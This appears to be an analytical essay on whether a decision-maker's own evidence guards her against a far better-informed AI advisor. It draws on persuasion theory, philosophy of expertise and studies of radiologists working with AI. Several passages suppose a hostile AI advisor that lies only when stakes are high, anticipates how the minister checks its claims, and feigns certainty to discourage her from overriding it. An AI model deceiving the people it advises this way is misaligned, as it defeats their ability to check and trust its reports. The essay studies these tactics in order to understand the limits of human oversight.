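# Does a decision-maker's own information still protect against a far better-informed AI advisor?

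## What is being asked, and what counts as independent information?

People who decide on behalf of others have long relied on advisors who know more than they do and may prefer a different outcome. The usual safeguard is that the decision-maker has some information of her own and can use it to check part of what she hears. Economists study how well this safeguard works in research on persuasion. Computer scientists study a related problem, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Both literatures now apply to AI systems, which may have far more information about a matter than any human advisor could, and may also predict the person they advise fairly well.

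Suppose a minister has an hour to decide whether to evacuate a valley below a dam after a week of heavy rain. An AI system with access to every sensor on the dam recommends that people stay. The minister's only information of her own is a report from an engineer in her department, who walked the dam that morning and was worried by the seepage. The engineer is right about such things more often than not. The company that runs the dam supplied the AI system, and an evacuation would cost the company a great deal, so the minister cannot rule out that the recommendation is biased towards staying. She cannot redo the calculation, and she has time for perhaps one phone call.

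In the theory, the AI system is the *advisor*, the better-informed party who sends advice, and the minister is the *decision-maker*, who receives it and chooses the action. The engineer's report is a *private signal*, meaning evidence about the matter that reaches her by a route the advisor does not control. The phone call is a *check*, which is any step she takes to test what the advisor told her. Her *unaided payoff* is what she would get on average by deciding on her own information alone. Her information protects her in a weak sense if her average payoff with the advisor is at least her unaided payoff, which can be true even if the advisor gives her nothing of value. It protects her in a stronger sense if it also gets her a good share of what the advisor knows.

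Some politicians say openly that they consult such systems. In October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, published an answer from Google's Gemini to defend having the heads of investigative agencies attend cabinet meetings. His office said he had used it to verify legal facts, not to make decisions, according to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026). In the most consequential case, *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Time magazine report that Donald Trump asked the chatbot Grok in December 2025 how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president. Grok answered that many would celebrate, and American forces seized the Venezuelan president the following month. The account of the exchange rests on one unnamed official and does not establish that the answer changed anything. Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT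 for ministerial business* (2026) reports that neither Britain's technology secretary nor its AI minister had used a chatbot for ministerial work, though the previous technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had used ChatGPT for policy advice.

### What the advisor may know

Saying that an AI advisor "knows" a fact means here that its advice can vary with that fact, and implies nothing about the machine's inner life. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in their survey *Information Design*, point out that the advisor need not observe the fact as long as its advice can vary with it. A doctor who chooses a diagnostic test has not yet observed the patient's condition, but the test result will depend on it. On this reading, an AI advisor's possible advantages over the minister differ in what its recommendation can depend on.

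The recommendation can depend on the actual state of the dam. This is superior knowledge of the world, which is what people usually mean when they call a system superhuman.

The system's arguments can also depend on what the engineer wrote. If the report sits on a server that the system can read, the system can argue one way to a minister holding a worrying report and another way to a minister holding a reassuring one. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, use the term *omniscient persuasion* for the extreme case, in which the advisor knows both the truth and the decision-maker's private signal. Economists had mostly studied advisors who cannot see the signal. Bergemann and Morris think omniscience is sometimes the more natural assumption, and give the example of a bank regulator who knows which newspapers and public reports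 a depositor has read. When the advisor is not omniscient, the signal's *predictability* is the probability that the advisor guesses it correctly.

The recommendation can also depend on how the minister will check it. Suppose she always phones the dam's control room and asks about the water level. A system that predicts this can be accurate about the water level and mislead her about the seepage. Keeping the engineer's report secret would not protect her from this, and varying her phone calls would not protect her from a system that has read the report.

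These advantages need not come together. A system might know more about hydrology than anyone else but nothing about what information the minister has, while a much weaker system with access to her mail might know what she has but little hydrology. Knowing that an advisor is "far better informed" is therefore not enough to determine how safe she is.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, rather than by paying people, threatening them or making the action easier. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) provides the standard model and introduces it with a courtroom example.

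A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. Both start from a probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty, called the *prior*. Since both kinds of mistake are equally bad for the judge, she convicts when her probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent and, by assumption, does what the prosecutor wants.) She has no evidence of her own. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order and whom to subpoena, and must by law report the result in full.

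An investigation matters only for how often it leads to each recommendation. The prosecutor's best choice always leads to "convict" when the defendant is guilty. When he is innocent, it leads to "convict" with probability 3/7 and "acquit" with probability 4/7.

What should the judge believe on hearing "convict"? Bayes' rule gives the answer. It takes all the ways in which the evidence could have arisen and asks what share of them involve guilt:

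P(guilty, given "convict") = P("convict", given guilty) × P(guilty) / P("convict")

The numerator is 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. The denominator adds the innocent defendants who receive the same recommendation, which gives 0.3 + (3/7 × 0.7) = 0.6. The result is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, just enough for her to convict. If she hears "acquit", she knows the defendant is innocent, because no guilty defendant gets that recommendation.

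So out of 100 defendants she convicts 60, though she knows that only 30 are guilty. She reasons correctly and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Her verdict is right in 70 cases: the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits. If she had heard nothing, she would have acquitted everyone and also been right in 70 cases. Her unaided payoff is therefore 0.7 per case, and the investigation has not raised it.

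The prosecutor cannot do better by recommending conviction for more innocent defendants. The table shows what happens as he varies the share of innocent defendants he recommends convicting, while always recommending conviction for the guilty.

| Share of innocent defendants with "convict" | Judge's belief in guilt on hearing "convict" | Convictions per 100 | Judge right per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
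| 0 | 1.00 | 30 | 100 |
| 1/4 | 0.63 | 47.5 | 82.5 |
| 3/7 | 0.50 | 60 | 70 |
| 1/2 | 0.46 | 0 | 70 |

At one half, the recommendation is too weak to act on, and the judge acquits everyone again. A rational person's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to her belief before it; here 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Since the judge convicts only when her belief in guilt is at least 0.5, and her beliefs must average 0.3, she can convict at most 0.3/0.5 = 60% of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this averaging condition, which is surprisingly loose, is the only limit that rationality places on what an advisor can make someone believe.

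Under the optimal rule, the judge is certain when she acquits but indifferent between the two verdicts when she convicts. The prosecutor can bring her to exactly that point of indifference because he controls all the information. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that even a small amount of further evidence at that point would raise her payoff. If she had a signal of her own, it would be harder for the prosecutor to bring her there.

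### Commitment and cheap talk

The prosecutor's success depends on *commitment*: he has fixed a rule for what to say in each case, he cannot depart from it, and the judge knows the rule. The persuasion model differs from *cheap talk* mainly in timing. In the persuasion model, as Bergemann and Morris describe it in their survey, the advisor chooses the rule before the truth is known. In cheap talk, the advisor learns the truth first and can then send any message without penalty.

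Without commitment, a prosecutor who knows the truth and can say anything will say "convict" every time, since he gains from a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge understands this, so she learns nothing from the word, her belief that the defendant is guilty stays at 0.3, and she acquits everyone. Convictions fall from 60 in 100 cases to 0, but she is still right in 70. Even when a sender can say anything without penalty, messages can carry some information if the two sides' interests overlap, as the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982, but this prosecutor's and judge's interests overlap too little.

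Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that the commitment assumption is strong, and defend it with cases where something outside the model enforces it. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and leading journals will consider a clinical trial only if researchers registered it before enrolling patients. They also prove that an advisor gains at least as much under commitment as in any other communication game, including cheap talk. Their model is therefore useful even without commitment, because it puts an upper bound on what an advisor can gain from a rational listener.

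An AI advisor meets only half of the assumption. Its answers come from a fixed set of weights, the numbers that training produced, and these resemble a rule, which may be partly random, as the prosecutor's is. But the assumption also requires the listener to know the rule, and with an AI advisor she does not. The judge can never fall below her unaided payoff, because she knows the figure of 3/7 and can ignore the recommendation if it is too weak. No minister has such a figure for the system that advises her, and if she guesses it wrongly, the guarantee no longer holds.

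### What makes information independent

The engineer's report counts as a private signal only if its errors don't depend on the advisor and it reaches the minister without passing through the advisor. The 2016 paper by Bergemann and Morris uses the same idea in an example about a bank. A depositor gets a signal, independent of the regulator, that is correct with the same probability, above one half, whether or not the bank is solvent.

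"Independent" here means that, given the actual condition of the dam, the system contributes nothing to the engineer's mistakes. The report and the recommendation will still usually agree if the system is honest, because both track the dam's condition.

How much a second warning should raise the minister's confidence depends on whether its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose she begins at even odds that the dam is in danger, the system is honest and has not seen the engineer's report, and each source is right 80% of the time. Both warn of danger. If their errors are independent, the chance of two correct warnings when the danger is real is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chance of two false warnings when it is not is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Bayes' rule then puts the probability of danger at 0.64/0.68, or about 94%. If the engineer copied the reading off the system's display, the second warning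 adds nothing and she should stay at 80%. She cannot distinguish these cases from the two reports alone. The 94% figure would also be wrong if an old survey of the ground had misled both the engineer and the system, even though neither had copied the other.

By this standard, asking the same system a second question does not yield a private signal. After President Lee published an answer he got from Gemini, opposition politicians asked it their own questions and got answers that supported their side, according to The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026). One told a parliamentary audit that Gemini had called regular attendance by the agency's chief inappropriate. Neither side gained a source outside Gemini. The contradictory answers are still of some use as a check, because they show everyone involved that the answer varies with the question.

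Following up the sources that a chatbot names is a better but still imperfect check. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson, answering a journalist's questions in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026), points out that a source named by a chatbot may not be the material from which it generated its answer. She adds that a reader can always open the source and see whether it agrees with the answer, if someone sets aside the resources to do so. The source's text is outside the advisor's control, unless an AI system helped write it, but the advisor still chose which source to name.

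Independent information need not be secret. A morning newspaper can meet both conditions even though anyone can read it. An advisor with a copy cannot change the paper, but can fit its advice around what the decision-maker has already read there. Likewise, the engineer's report may be first-hand and right eight times in ten, but the system may still have had the text before it produced its recommendation.

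## If the advisor knows far more, why should one's own evidence count at all?

Suppose the engineer who walked the dam is right only 60% of the time, while the AI system, if honest, is right 99% of the time. When they disagree, the minister can use the engineer's report in two ways, even though siding with the engineer looks foolish. She can treat it as an *estimate* of whether the dam is in danger and weigh it against the system's estimate. She can also treat it as a *test* of the system, because a recommendation that clashes with other evidence is some reason to doubt its source. As the system's knowledge grows, the report becomes less useful as an estimate, but it can remain just as useful as a test, or become more so.

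### One decision at even odds

Assume that danger and safety are equally likely beforehand, that both kinds of mistake cost the same, and that the engineer's errors are independent of the system's. A hostile system knows as much as an honest one but wants the minister to choose wrongly, so it states the opposite of what it finds and is right 1% of the time. Let t be her *trust*, the probability she gives to the system's being honest. The chance that its statement is right is then

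q = 0.99t + 0.01(1 − t) = 0.01 + 0.98t

Now the system reports that the dam is safe and the engineer reports that it is in danger. The dam is safe if the system is right and the engineer wrong, which has weight 0.4q. It is in danger if the reverse is true, which has weight 0.6(1 − q). The minister should go with the system only if the first weight is larger. That requires q above 0.6, and so t above 0.59/0.98, or about 60%.

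If her trust t is below about 40%, she should do the opposite of what the system recommends, even when the engineer agrees with it. This follows from the condition 0.6q < 0.4(1 − q), which gives q < 0.4 and t < 0.39/0.98. If her trust is between about 40% and 60%, she should act on the engineer's report whatever the system recommends.

| Trust in the system | Best rule | Right per 100 without the engineer | Right per 100 with the engineer |
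|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Do the opposite of the advice | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| 30% | Do the opposite of the advice | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| 45% | Follow the engineer | 54.9 | 60 |
| 50% | Follow the engineer | 50 | 60 |
| 55% | Follow the engineer | 54.9 | 60 |
| 70% | Follow the advice | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| 90% | Follow the advice | 89.2 | 89.2 |

Outside the middle band of trust, the report never changes what she does, so it adds nothing to her average payoff. The band narrows as the system's knowledge grows. If an honest system were right only 60% of the time, like the engineer, the band would cover every level of trust. At 70% it runs from 25% to 75%, and at 80% from 33% to 67%. Even for a system that never errs, it runs from 40% to 60%. More knowledge can't narrow it further, because her remaining doubt is about the system's honesty.

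The narrow band depends heavily on the assumption that both mistakes are equally bad. Suppose instead that failing to evacuate a valley in danger is nine times as bad as evacuating for nothing, so the minister should evacuate whenever the chance of danger is above 10%. Her trust in the system is 90%, and it reports that the dam is safe. The chance of danger is then about 15% if her engineer is worried, so she should evacuate, and about 7% if the engineer is reassuring, so she should not. The engineer's 60% signal now determines what she should do, although it was useless at this level of trust when both mistakes were equally bad.

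The calculation also makes the hostile system too easy to deal with. An advisor that always lies is as informative as one that never does, since the listener can reverse what it says. If a hostile system lied half the time, she could learn nothing from its answers. She should then follow the engineer when her trust is below about 20% and the system when it is above. The dam company, however, wants people to stay whether or not the dam is sound. If a hostile system always says "safe", she should follow a worried engineer whenever her trust is below about 34%. A system that is truthful on ordinary days and lies only when it has most to gain is harder to handle than any of these. If it lied on five days in a hundred, it would still be right about 94% of the time, and relying on that average would badly mislead her on the day it lied.

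### Testing the advisor

The engineer's report is a slightly better test of a system that knows more. The engineer disagrees with the more knowledgeable system in about 40% of cases if it is honest (0.99 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 0.6) and about 60% if it is hostile. If the minister starts with 90% trust, one disagreement lowers it to about 86%. With a less knowledgeable system, right 70% of the time if honest and 30% if hostile, the same disagreement would lower her trust only to about 88%, because an honest mistake would be a more plausible explanation.

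The fall in the minister's trust from 90% to 86% does not change this decision, but she carries the lower trust into the next one, and further disagreements would lower it again. A test can also be much stronger than this, because it can be about something other than the question she has to decide. Suppose the system gives a figure for the water level, and the minister learns by phoning the control room that the figure is false. If an honest system gets such details right 99% of the time and a hostile one 1%, her trust falls from 90% to about 8%, even though she has learned nothing about the seepage and still could not say how likely the dam is to fail. She would need to rival the advisor's knowledge of the dam to improve on its estimate, but to test the advisor she only needs reliable evidence about something it has said.

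A correct water level should raise her trust, but not to the 99.9% calculated here. That figure rests on the assumption that a hostile system lies about everything, and one that expected the phone call would make sure to get the water level right.

### Does an authority's word replace one's own reasons?

Philosophers have long disputed what a layperson should do with her own reasons once an expert has spoken. In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces her other reasons rather than adding to them, a view usually called *preemption*. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains that on Zagzebski's account the person still remembers her other reasons but stops weighing them, much as a driver stops at a red light without asking whether she is in a hurry.

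The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz and concerns track records. Suppose someone knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than she does, but still follows her own judgment whenever she feels sure enough. She does as well as the authority when she follows it and worse when she overrules it, so she would do best never to overrule it.

The dam numbers support Raz, provided the minister knows that the system is honest. Over 100 such decisions, the engineer and the system disagree about 40 times, and the engineer is right in fewer than one of those cases. If the minister sides with the engineer every time, she is right 60 times instead of 99. If she does so in only one disagreement in ten, she is right about 95 times. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one otherwise. In Lackey's account of it, people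 guess green about 75% of the time, while rats always choose green. The rats are therefore right 75% of the time, while the people are right only 62.5% of the time if their guesses are unrelated to the flashes.

Lackey objects that preemption leaves people defenceless against bad authorities. Someone raised among white supremacists may sincerely judge that she does best by believing what her community believes. If a churchgoer takes his pastor as a moral authority and the pastor tells him that women are morally inferior to men, preemption requires him to set aside everything he knows to the contrary. Lackey instead treats experts as advisors whose testimony is evidence to weigh with the rest. *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, her later paper, adds an objection about experts who prey on the people who trust them, which is closer to the minister's case.

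If the minister knows that the system is honest, both views recommend the same action. When she weighs everything together, a contrary report from the engineer lowers her confidence in the system's answer from 99% to 98.5%, and she still follows it. The views differ when she is unsure whether the system is honest. Raz's argument assumes that she has already identified a reliable authority, and the engineer's report is part of her evidence on whether she has. If she sets the report aside because the system has answered, she loses a way of finding out that she should not have treated the system as an authority. *Preemptive Authority*, a paper on outrageous expert judgments, describes a widely shared intuition that an expert's obviously false claim is an excellent reason to dispute the expert's authority. A defender of preemption could accept this by counting evidence about the authority while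 excluding evidence about the question, but the engineer's report is evidence about both.

Constantin and Grundmann give a narrower defence of preemption in *Epistemic Authority*. They argue that a layperson should stop relying on her own evidence because the authority's belief typically results from a better evaluation of that same evidence. This suggests that if the engineer's report never reached the system, the minister should add it to the system's answer, since the system cannot have evaluated it. If an honest system has read the report, its answer already takes the report into account, and she would count it twice by adding it again.

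Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the dispute to AI systems and favors weighing all the evidence. He argues that the case against preemption is stronger for AI than for human experts, partly because users who have often seen a system succeed may assume that it has already considered their own reasons. He also cites the philosopher Katherine Dormandy among those who object that preemption cuts people off from their own grounds for belief. He adds that an opaque system gives them no reasons to replace those grounds.

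Lange's rule is to defer unless the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or repeated error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. The user's own evidence serves as an estimate in the last case and as a test when it is used to detect bias. The rule is sensible, but it helps less against an advisor that hides its bias. Lange finds deferring to AI attractive partly because such systems work without social or economic pressures, but the company that supplied the minister's system faces plenty of both.

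### How a novice can judge an expert

If trust matters this much, the minister needs a way to decide how much to trust the advisor without being a hydrologist. Alvin Goldman's 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the arguments the rival experts make, whether other experts agree with them, how third parties such as credentialing bodies rate them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

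Some of these checks work less well for an AI advisor. A system that is good at arguing can sound convincing on either side. Goldman pointed out that agreement among experts counts for little if they all repeat one source, and several AI systems may share training data. Interests are easier to establish, since the minister can find out who supplied the system. Goldman put most hope in track records, because a novice can often confirm a claim later that she couldn't assess when the expert made it. Most people can't calculate when an eclipse will happen, for example, but anyone can see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. A track record is still weak protection against an advisor that waits for an important case before lying.

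Lackey cites Sarah McGrath's observation that morality has no uncontroversial, independent check on who is an expert. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), calls fields like this *cognitive islands*, meaning that one needs the expertise oneself to recognise it in others. A novice has to choose her advisors with the same untrained judgment she hoped they would correct. If that judgment is slightly flawed, she tends to choose advisors who share the flaw, and their advice makes it worse.

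Events can show, perhaps disastrously, whether the dam holds, but no outside test can show whether it is fair to flood farmland upstream to save a town. A minister can check the facts in a system's argument about fairness, but a system that is right about the facts may still give bad advice about what is fair. She can still use her own moral judgment to estimate what is fair and to test the advisor, but that test is only as reliable as her judgment.

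### What people know that algorithms do not

The arithmetic is based on the assumption that the engineer knows something the system doesn't. Most of the direct evidence that people have such information comes from medicine.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied 3,617 emergency-room patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors can use a risk score with nine inputs to help decide which of these patients to admit. Among patients with the same score, the doctors' decisions still predicted who would suffer a serious complication, for most values of the score. The decisions were also informative on average among patients with nine identical inputs, whom no algorithm using only those inputs could tell apart. Most of these 669 groups, however, held only a handful of patients. The doctors had examined the patients, which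 gave them information beyond the nine inputs. A nine-input score is easier to beat than a current AI system, but any system that receives only those nine inputs faces the same limit.

People can contribute information without being good forecasters, as *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur et al., 2023) pointed out. An engineer who exaggerates every danger will make poor predictions, but if her warnings are stronger for dams that are really at risk, a listener who knows she exaggerates can still learn from them.

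Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, examined 500 chest X-rays that eight leading algorithms had assessed for a collapsed lung. All eight classified 148 of them, nearly 30%, as showing the condition. Judged against a panel's majority vote, three other radiologists each correctly identified some of the healthy patients in this group. These radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they had no extra evidence and were reading the same image differently. The result also shows that consulting several similar systems offers little protection.

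The radiologists' opinions were informative, but the hospital would have gained almost nothing or done worse by simply replacing the algorithms' answers with them. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and the other 42 were false alarms. One radiologist corrected 18 of the false alarms but missed 17 real cases, a net gain of one patient. Another corrected 20 and missed 29, a net loss of nine.

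The largest of these studies, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), had 227 professional radiologists assess cases drawn from 324 patient records. Every radiologist saw the X-rays, and the researchers varied whether they also saw an AI prediction, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI used only the X-ray and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured by agreement with a panel of five specialists. Seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. An ideal combination of a radiologist's judgment and the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

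So the human information did help, though only modestly. Part of this advantage may be temporary. The AI lacked the clinical history because privacy rules and practical obstacles make such records hard to collect for training, but a hospital could give them to a newer system. What a doctor notices at the bedside, or an engineer on the dam, is harder to supply because somebody has to observe it and write it down first.

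### The cost of overriding an advisor who was right

In the same experiment, showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.88, where Bayes' rule requires a weight of 1 for each. The radiologists also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray. When the AI was nearly certain that a condition was absent, radiologists who saw its prediction still did worse than the AI alone. When the AI was unsure, radiologists who saw its prediction did better than the AI alone, but those who had not seen it did best.

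That pattern suggests that people should override the system only when it is unsure. This rule works only if the system reports its uncertainty honestly, as this one did. A hostile advisor could claim to be certain in exactly the cases where the minister's own evidence would help her most.

Other research also suggests that people make worse decisions when they distrust a good advisor. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) cites a review of 106 studies in which people and AI systems together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. It also cites work showing that many judges do worse when they override an algorithm's recommendations. None of this research concerns hostile systems, so it doesn't measure how much harm distrust prevents when the advisor doesn't deserve trust.

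Guo and Spiess propose that an algorithm should pick out a few facts about a case for the person to consider, instead of recommending an action. In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes, choosing up to ten facts to suit each home cut the error by more than half compared with always showing the same ones. The person can check these facts and combine them with what she already knows. Guo and Spiess assume in their main model that the algorithm's designer wants what the person wants, but they acknowledge that a designer with other aims could still mislead her by leaving out the most relevant facts.

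## Can a weak private signal restrain an advisor who cannot see it?

The dam calculations assumed that the AI system would give the same advice whether or not the minister had an engineer. A strategic advisor would adjust its advice to account for the engineer, and Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example shows how much difference that makes. Suppose the judge now has a private signal that points to guilt for 60% of guilty defendants and to innocence for 60% of innocent ones. The prosecutor knows how accurate the signal is but not which way it points, and its errors are independent of his investigation. Everything else is unchanged, so the judge still starts from a 0.3 probability of guilt and convicts at 0.5 or above.

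The figures for this judge are this report's own calculations, which apply the method Anton Kolotilin developed in *Optimal information disclosure* (2018) to the courtroom.

### A signal with no value on its own

Without the prosecutor, the judge has only her private signal. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, the signal points to guilt for 18 of the guilty and 28 of the innocent, so a defendant with a guilty signal is guilty with probability 18/46, or 39%. It points to innocence for 12 of the guilty and 42 of the innocent, so a defendant with an innocent signal is guilty with probability 12/54, or 22%. Because both probabilities are below 50%, the judge acquits everyone whatever the signal shows. She is right in 70 cases, so her payoff is 0.7, the same as it would be without the signal.

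The prosecutor's old investigation recommends convicting all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent. Before the judge had her own signal, that recommendation left her exactly 50% sure of guilt. Now she acquits if her signal points to innocence, which lowers the probability of guilt to 40%, and convicts if it points to guilt, which raises it to 60%. She convicts 18 guilty and 12 innocent people, so the prosecutor's convictions fall from 60 to 30, and she is right in 76 cases. A prosecutor who knows about the signal will therefore design a different investigation.

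### Two thresholds

To find his best design, it helps to separate what the judge learns from him and what she learns from her signal. Call the probability of guilt that his result alone would justify the *public belief*, and write it as m. If her signal points to guilt, she convicts when

0.6m ≥ 0.4(1 − m), which means m ≥ 0.4.

If her signal points to innocence, she convicts when

0.4m ≥ 0.6(1 − m), which means m ≥ 0.6.

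So a public belief of 0.6 or higher convinces her regardless of her own signal, and a belief below 0.4 never convinces her. Between those values, she follows her signal.

The prosecutor's results must still produce public beliefs that average 0.3. If he aims for 0.6, he can reach it in 0.3/0.6 = 50% of cases, with the belief at zero in the rest, and the judge always convicts at 0.6. If he aims for 0.4, he can reach it in 75% of cases, but the judge then convicts only when her own signal indicates guilt. At that public belief, this happens with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, so he would get only 36 convictions in 100 cases, compared with 50 if he aims for 0.6.

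His investigation now recommends convicting every guilty defendant and 2/7 of the innocent ones, down from 3/7. The judge convicts 30 guilty and 20 innocent people and acquits the other 50, all of them innocent. Convictions fall from 60 to 50, and her accuracy rises from 70% to 80%.

The signal still never changes her verdict. She convicts whenever the prosecutor recommends it, even when her own evidence points the other way, because at a public belief of 0.6 that evidence lowers her belief only to 50%, which is still enough to convict. If someone took the signal away without telling the prosecutor, she would still be right in 80 cases. She gains because the prosecutor cannot see her signal, so he must provide enough evidence to convince a judge who has seen something exculpating.

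### The same result as a picture

Kamenica and Gentzkow solve such problems with a graph. The horizontal axis shows the public belief, and the vertical axis shows the chance that the judge convicts at that belief.

| Public belief | Chance of conviction, no signal | Chance of conviction, 60% signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

A string stretched tightly over the top of the graph, starting from zero at the left, follows a line called the *concave envelope*. The prosecutor can reach any height on the string by mixing two results whose public beliefs average out to the prior, so his best conviction rate is the string's height at the prior of 0.3.

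When the judge has no signal, the string rises in a straight line from zero to a height of 1 at a belief of 0.5, so its height at a belief of 0.3 is 0.6. With the 60% signal, the string doesn't reach 1 until a belief of 0.6, which lowers its height at 0.3 to 0.5. The graph also has a corner at a belief of 0.4, where the chance of conviction is 0.48, but the string is above it at 0.67. The prosecutor therefore gains nothing from results that convince the judge only when the judge's signal points to guilt.

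Kolotilin compares the same choice to shopping on a budget. The prosecutor's budget is the prior, 0.3, and the price of a result is the public belief in guilt it must justify. If the judge's private signal has accuracy p, a result that always convinces her has a price of p and yields a certain conviction, or 1/p convictions per unit of budget. A result that convinces her only when her signal points to guilt has a lower price, 1 − p, and yields a conviction with probability 2p(1 − p), or 2p per unit. At 60% accuracy, the first result yields 1.67 convictions per unit and the second yields 1.2, so the first is better for the prosecutor. The two are equal when p is 1/√2, or about 70.7%, and above that the second is better.

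### When a better signal leaves her worse off

Until the signal reaches that accuracy, improving it helps the judge. With a signal of accuracy p, she convicts 0.3/p of all defendants, including every guilty one, so the share of cases she gets right is 1.3 − 0.3/p. At 69% accuracy, she is right in about 86.5% of cases. Even a signal this accurate has no value on its own, because it raises the probability of guilt to only 49% when it points to guilt.

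If her signal is right 75% of the time, the thresholds move apart to 0.25 and 0.75. Even without an investigation, she would convict whenever her signal pointed to guilt, because the prior of 0.3 is above the lower threshold. Convincing her when it points to innocence is now harder, and the prosecutor mostly stops trying.

His best investigation gives a strong result in 10% of cases, which puts the public belief at 0.75, and a weak result in the other 90%, which puts it at 0.25. After a strong result, the judge convicts whatever her own signal is. After a weak one, she convicts only if her signal points to guilt, which happens 37.5% of the time. She therefore convicts 10 + 33.75 = 43.75 defendants in 100.

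She is right in 75% of cases after either result, the same as with her signal alone, so the investigation now does nothing to improve her accuracy. Out of 30 guilty defendants, only 7.5 on average get the strong result, and she acquits between five and six, although the prosecutor could have designed an investigation that proved their guilt.

| Accuracy of the signal | Right per 100, signal alone | Right per 100, with the prosecutor | Convictions per 100 |
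|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| 60% | 70 | 80 | 50 |
| 69% | 70 | 86.5 | 43.5 |
| 75% | 75 | 75 | 43.8 |
| 90% | 90 | 90 | 38.5 |

When her signal's accuracy is just below 70.7%, she is right in nearly 88% of cases, but when it is just above, she is right in under 71%. To get back to 88%, she would need a signal that was right 88% of the time by itself. The prosecutor gets about 42 convictions in 100 on either side of the switch, so a choice that hardly matters to him leaves her with 17 fewer correct verdicts in 100.

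In Kolotilin's example, a school decides how to grade students whom an employer might hire. One student in five is good, and the employer hires anyone who is at least 50% likely to be good. The employer also interviews the student, and the interview is the private signal. When interviews are less than 70.7% accurate, employers hire every student with a good grade, however the interview went. Above that accuracy, the school inflates grades so much that employers hire a student with a good grade only if the interview also went well, and their gain from hiring drops to zero. Between 70.7% and 80%, the school places more students as interviews become more accurate. Kolotilin cites research showing that job interviews are unreliable and suggests that this may benefit employers, because it gives schools a reason to issue more informative transcripts.

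The effect also occurs when the receiver's private information varies continuously, as in *Optimal Information Disclosure* (Kolotilin, 2011), an earlier version of the paper. Kolotilin describes two almost identical cases. The sender reveals everything in one and nothing in the other, where the receiver is slightly better informed. But the same version notes that if the sender could also see the signal, making it more accurate would never hurt the receiver. *Experimental design to persuade* (Kolotilin, 2015) finds that more precise public information always lowers the sender's payoff.

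### Hiding how good the signal is

If a good signal can make the prosecutor stop trying to persuade her, the judge has a reason to understate its quality. Suppose her signal is right 75% of the time but the prosecutor believes it is right only 60% of the time. He aims for a public belief of 0.6, which is too low to convince her when her signal points to innocence. Out of 100 cases, he recommends conviction in 50, where she follows her signal and is right in 37.5. She is also right in the 50 where he recommends acquittal. Her total is 87.5, compared with 75 if he had known her signal's true quality.

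An advisor that gives advice many times could discover the deception. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) studies a sender who doesn't know how accurate the receiver's private source is and never sees what it reports. The paper's example is an online marketplace whose customers read an independent review site before they buy. The marketplace sees only whether each customer buys, but it knows each product's true quality. It can therefore learn about the reviews by varying what it reveals and observing at what point purchases change.

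Vurankaya and Topcu design a learning procedure whose total loss over T rounds, compared with a sender who knew the source's accuracy from the start, grows roughly as T to the power 3/4. The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but cutting it by a factor of ten takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. Computing the final rule can also take exponential time. A minister who faces one dam emergency in her career gives a system little to learn from, but a system that advises thousands of officials with similar sources could learn much more. It would learn how reliable such sources usually are, but it still couldn't see what any one minister's source had reported.

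### How general the result is

The judge's example has two possible truths, two verdicts and a two-valued signal. In *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, Kolotilin, Mylovanov, Zapechelnyuk and colleagues (2017) allow a whole range of truths and receivers, but they assume that the receiver's private information is about her own preferences, which in the dam case would mean how much risk the minister would accept before ordering an evacuation. The 2016 working version shows that, whatever rule the sender chooses, each type of receiver does at least as well as she would with no disclosure and no better than she would with full disclosure.

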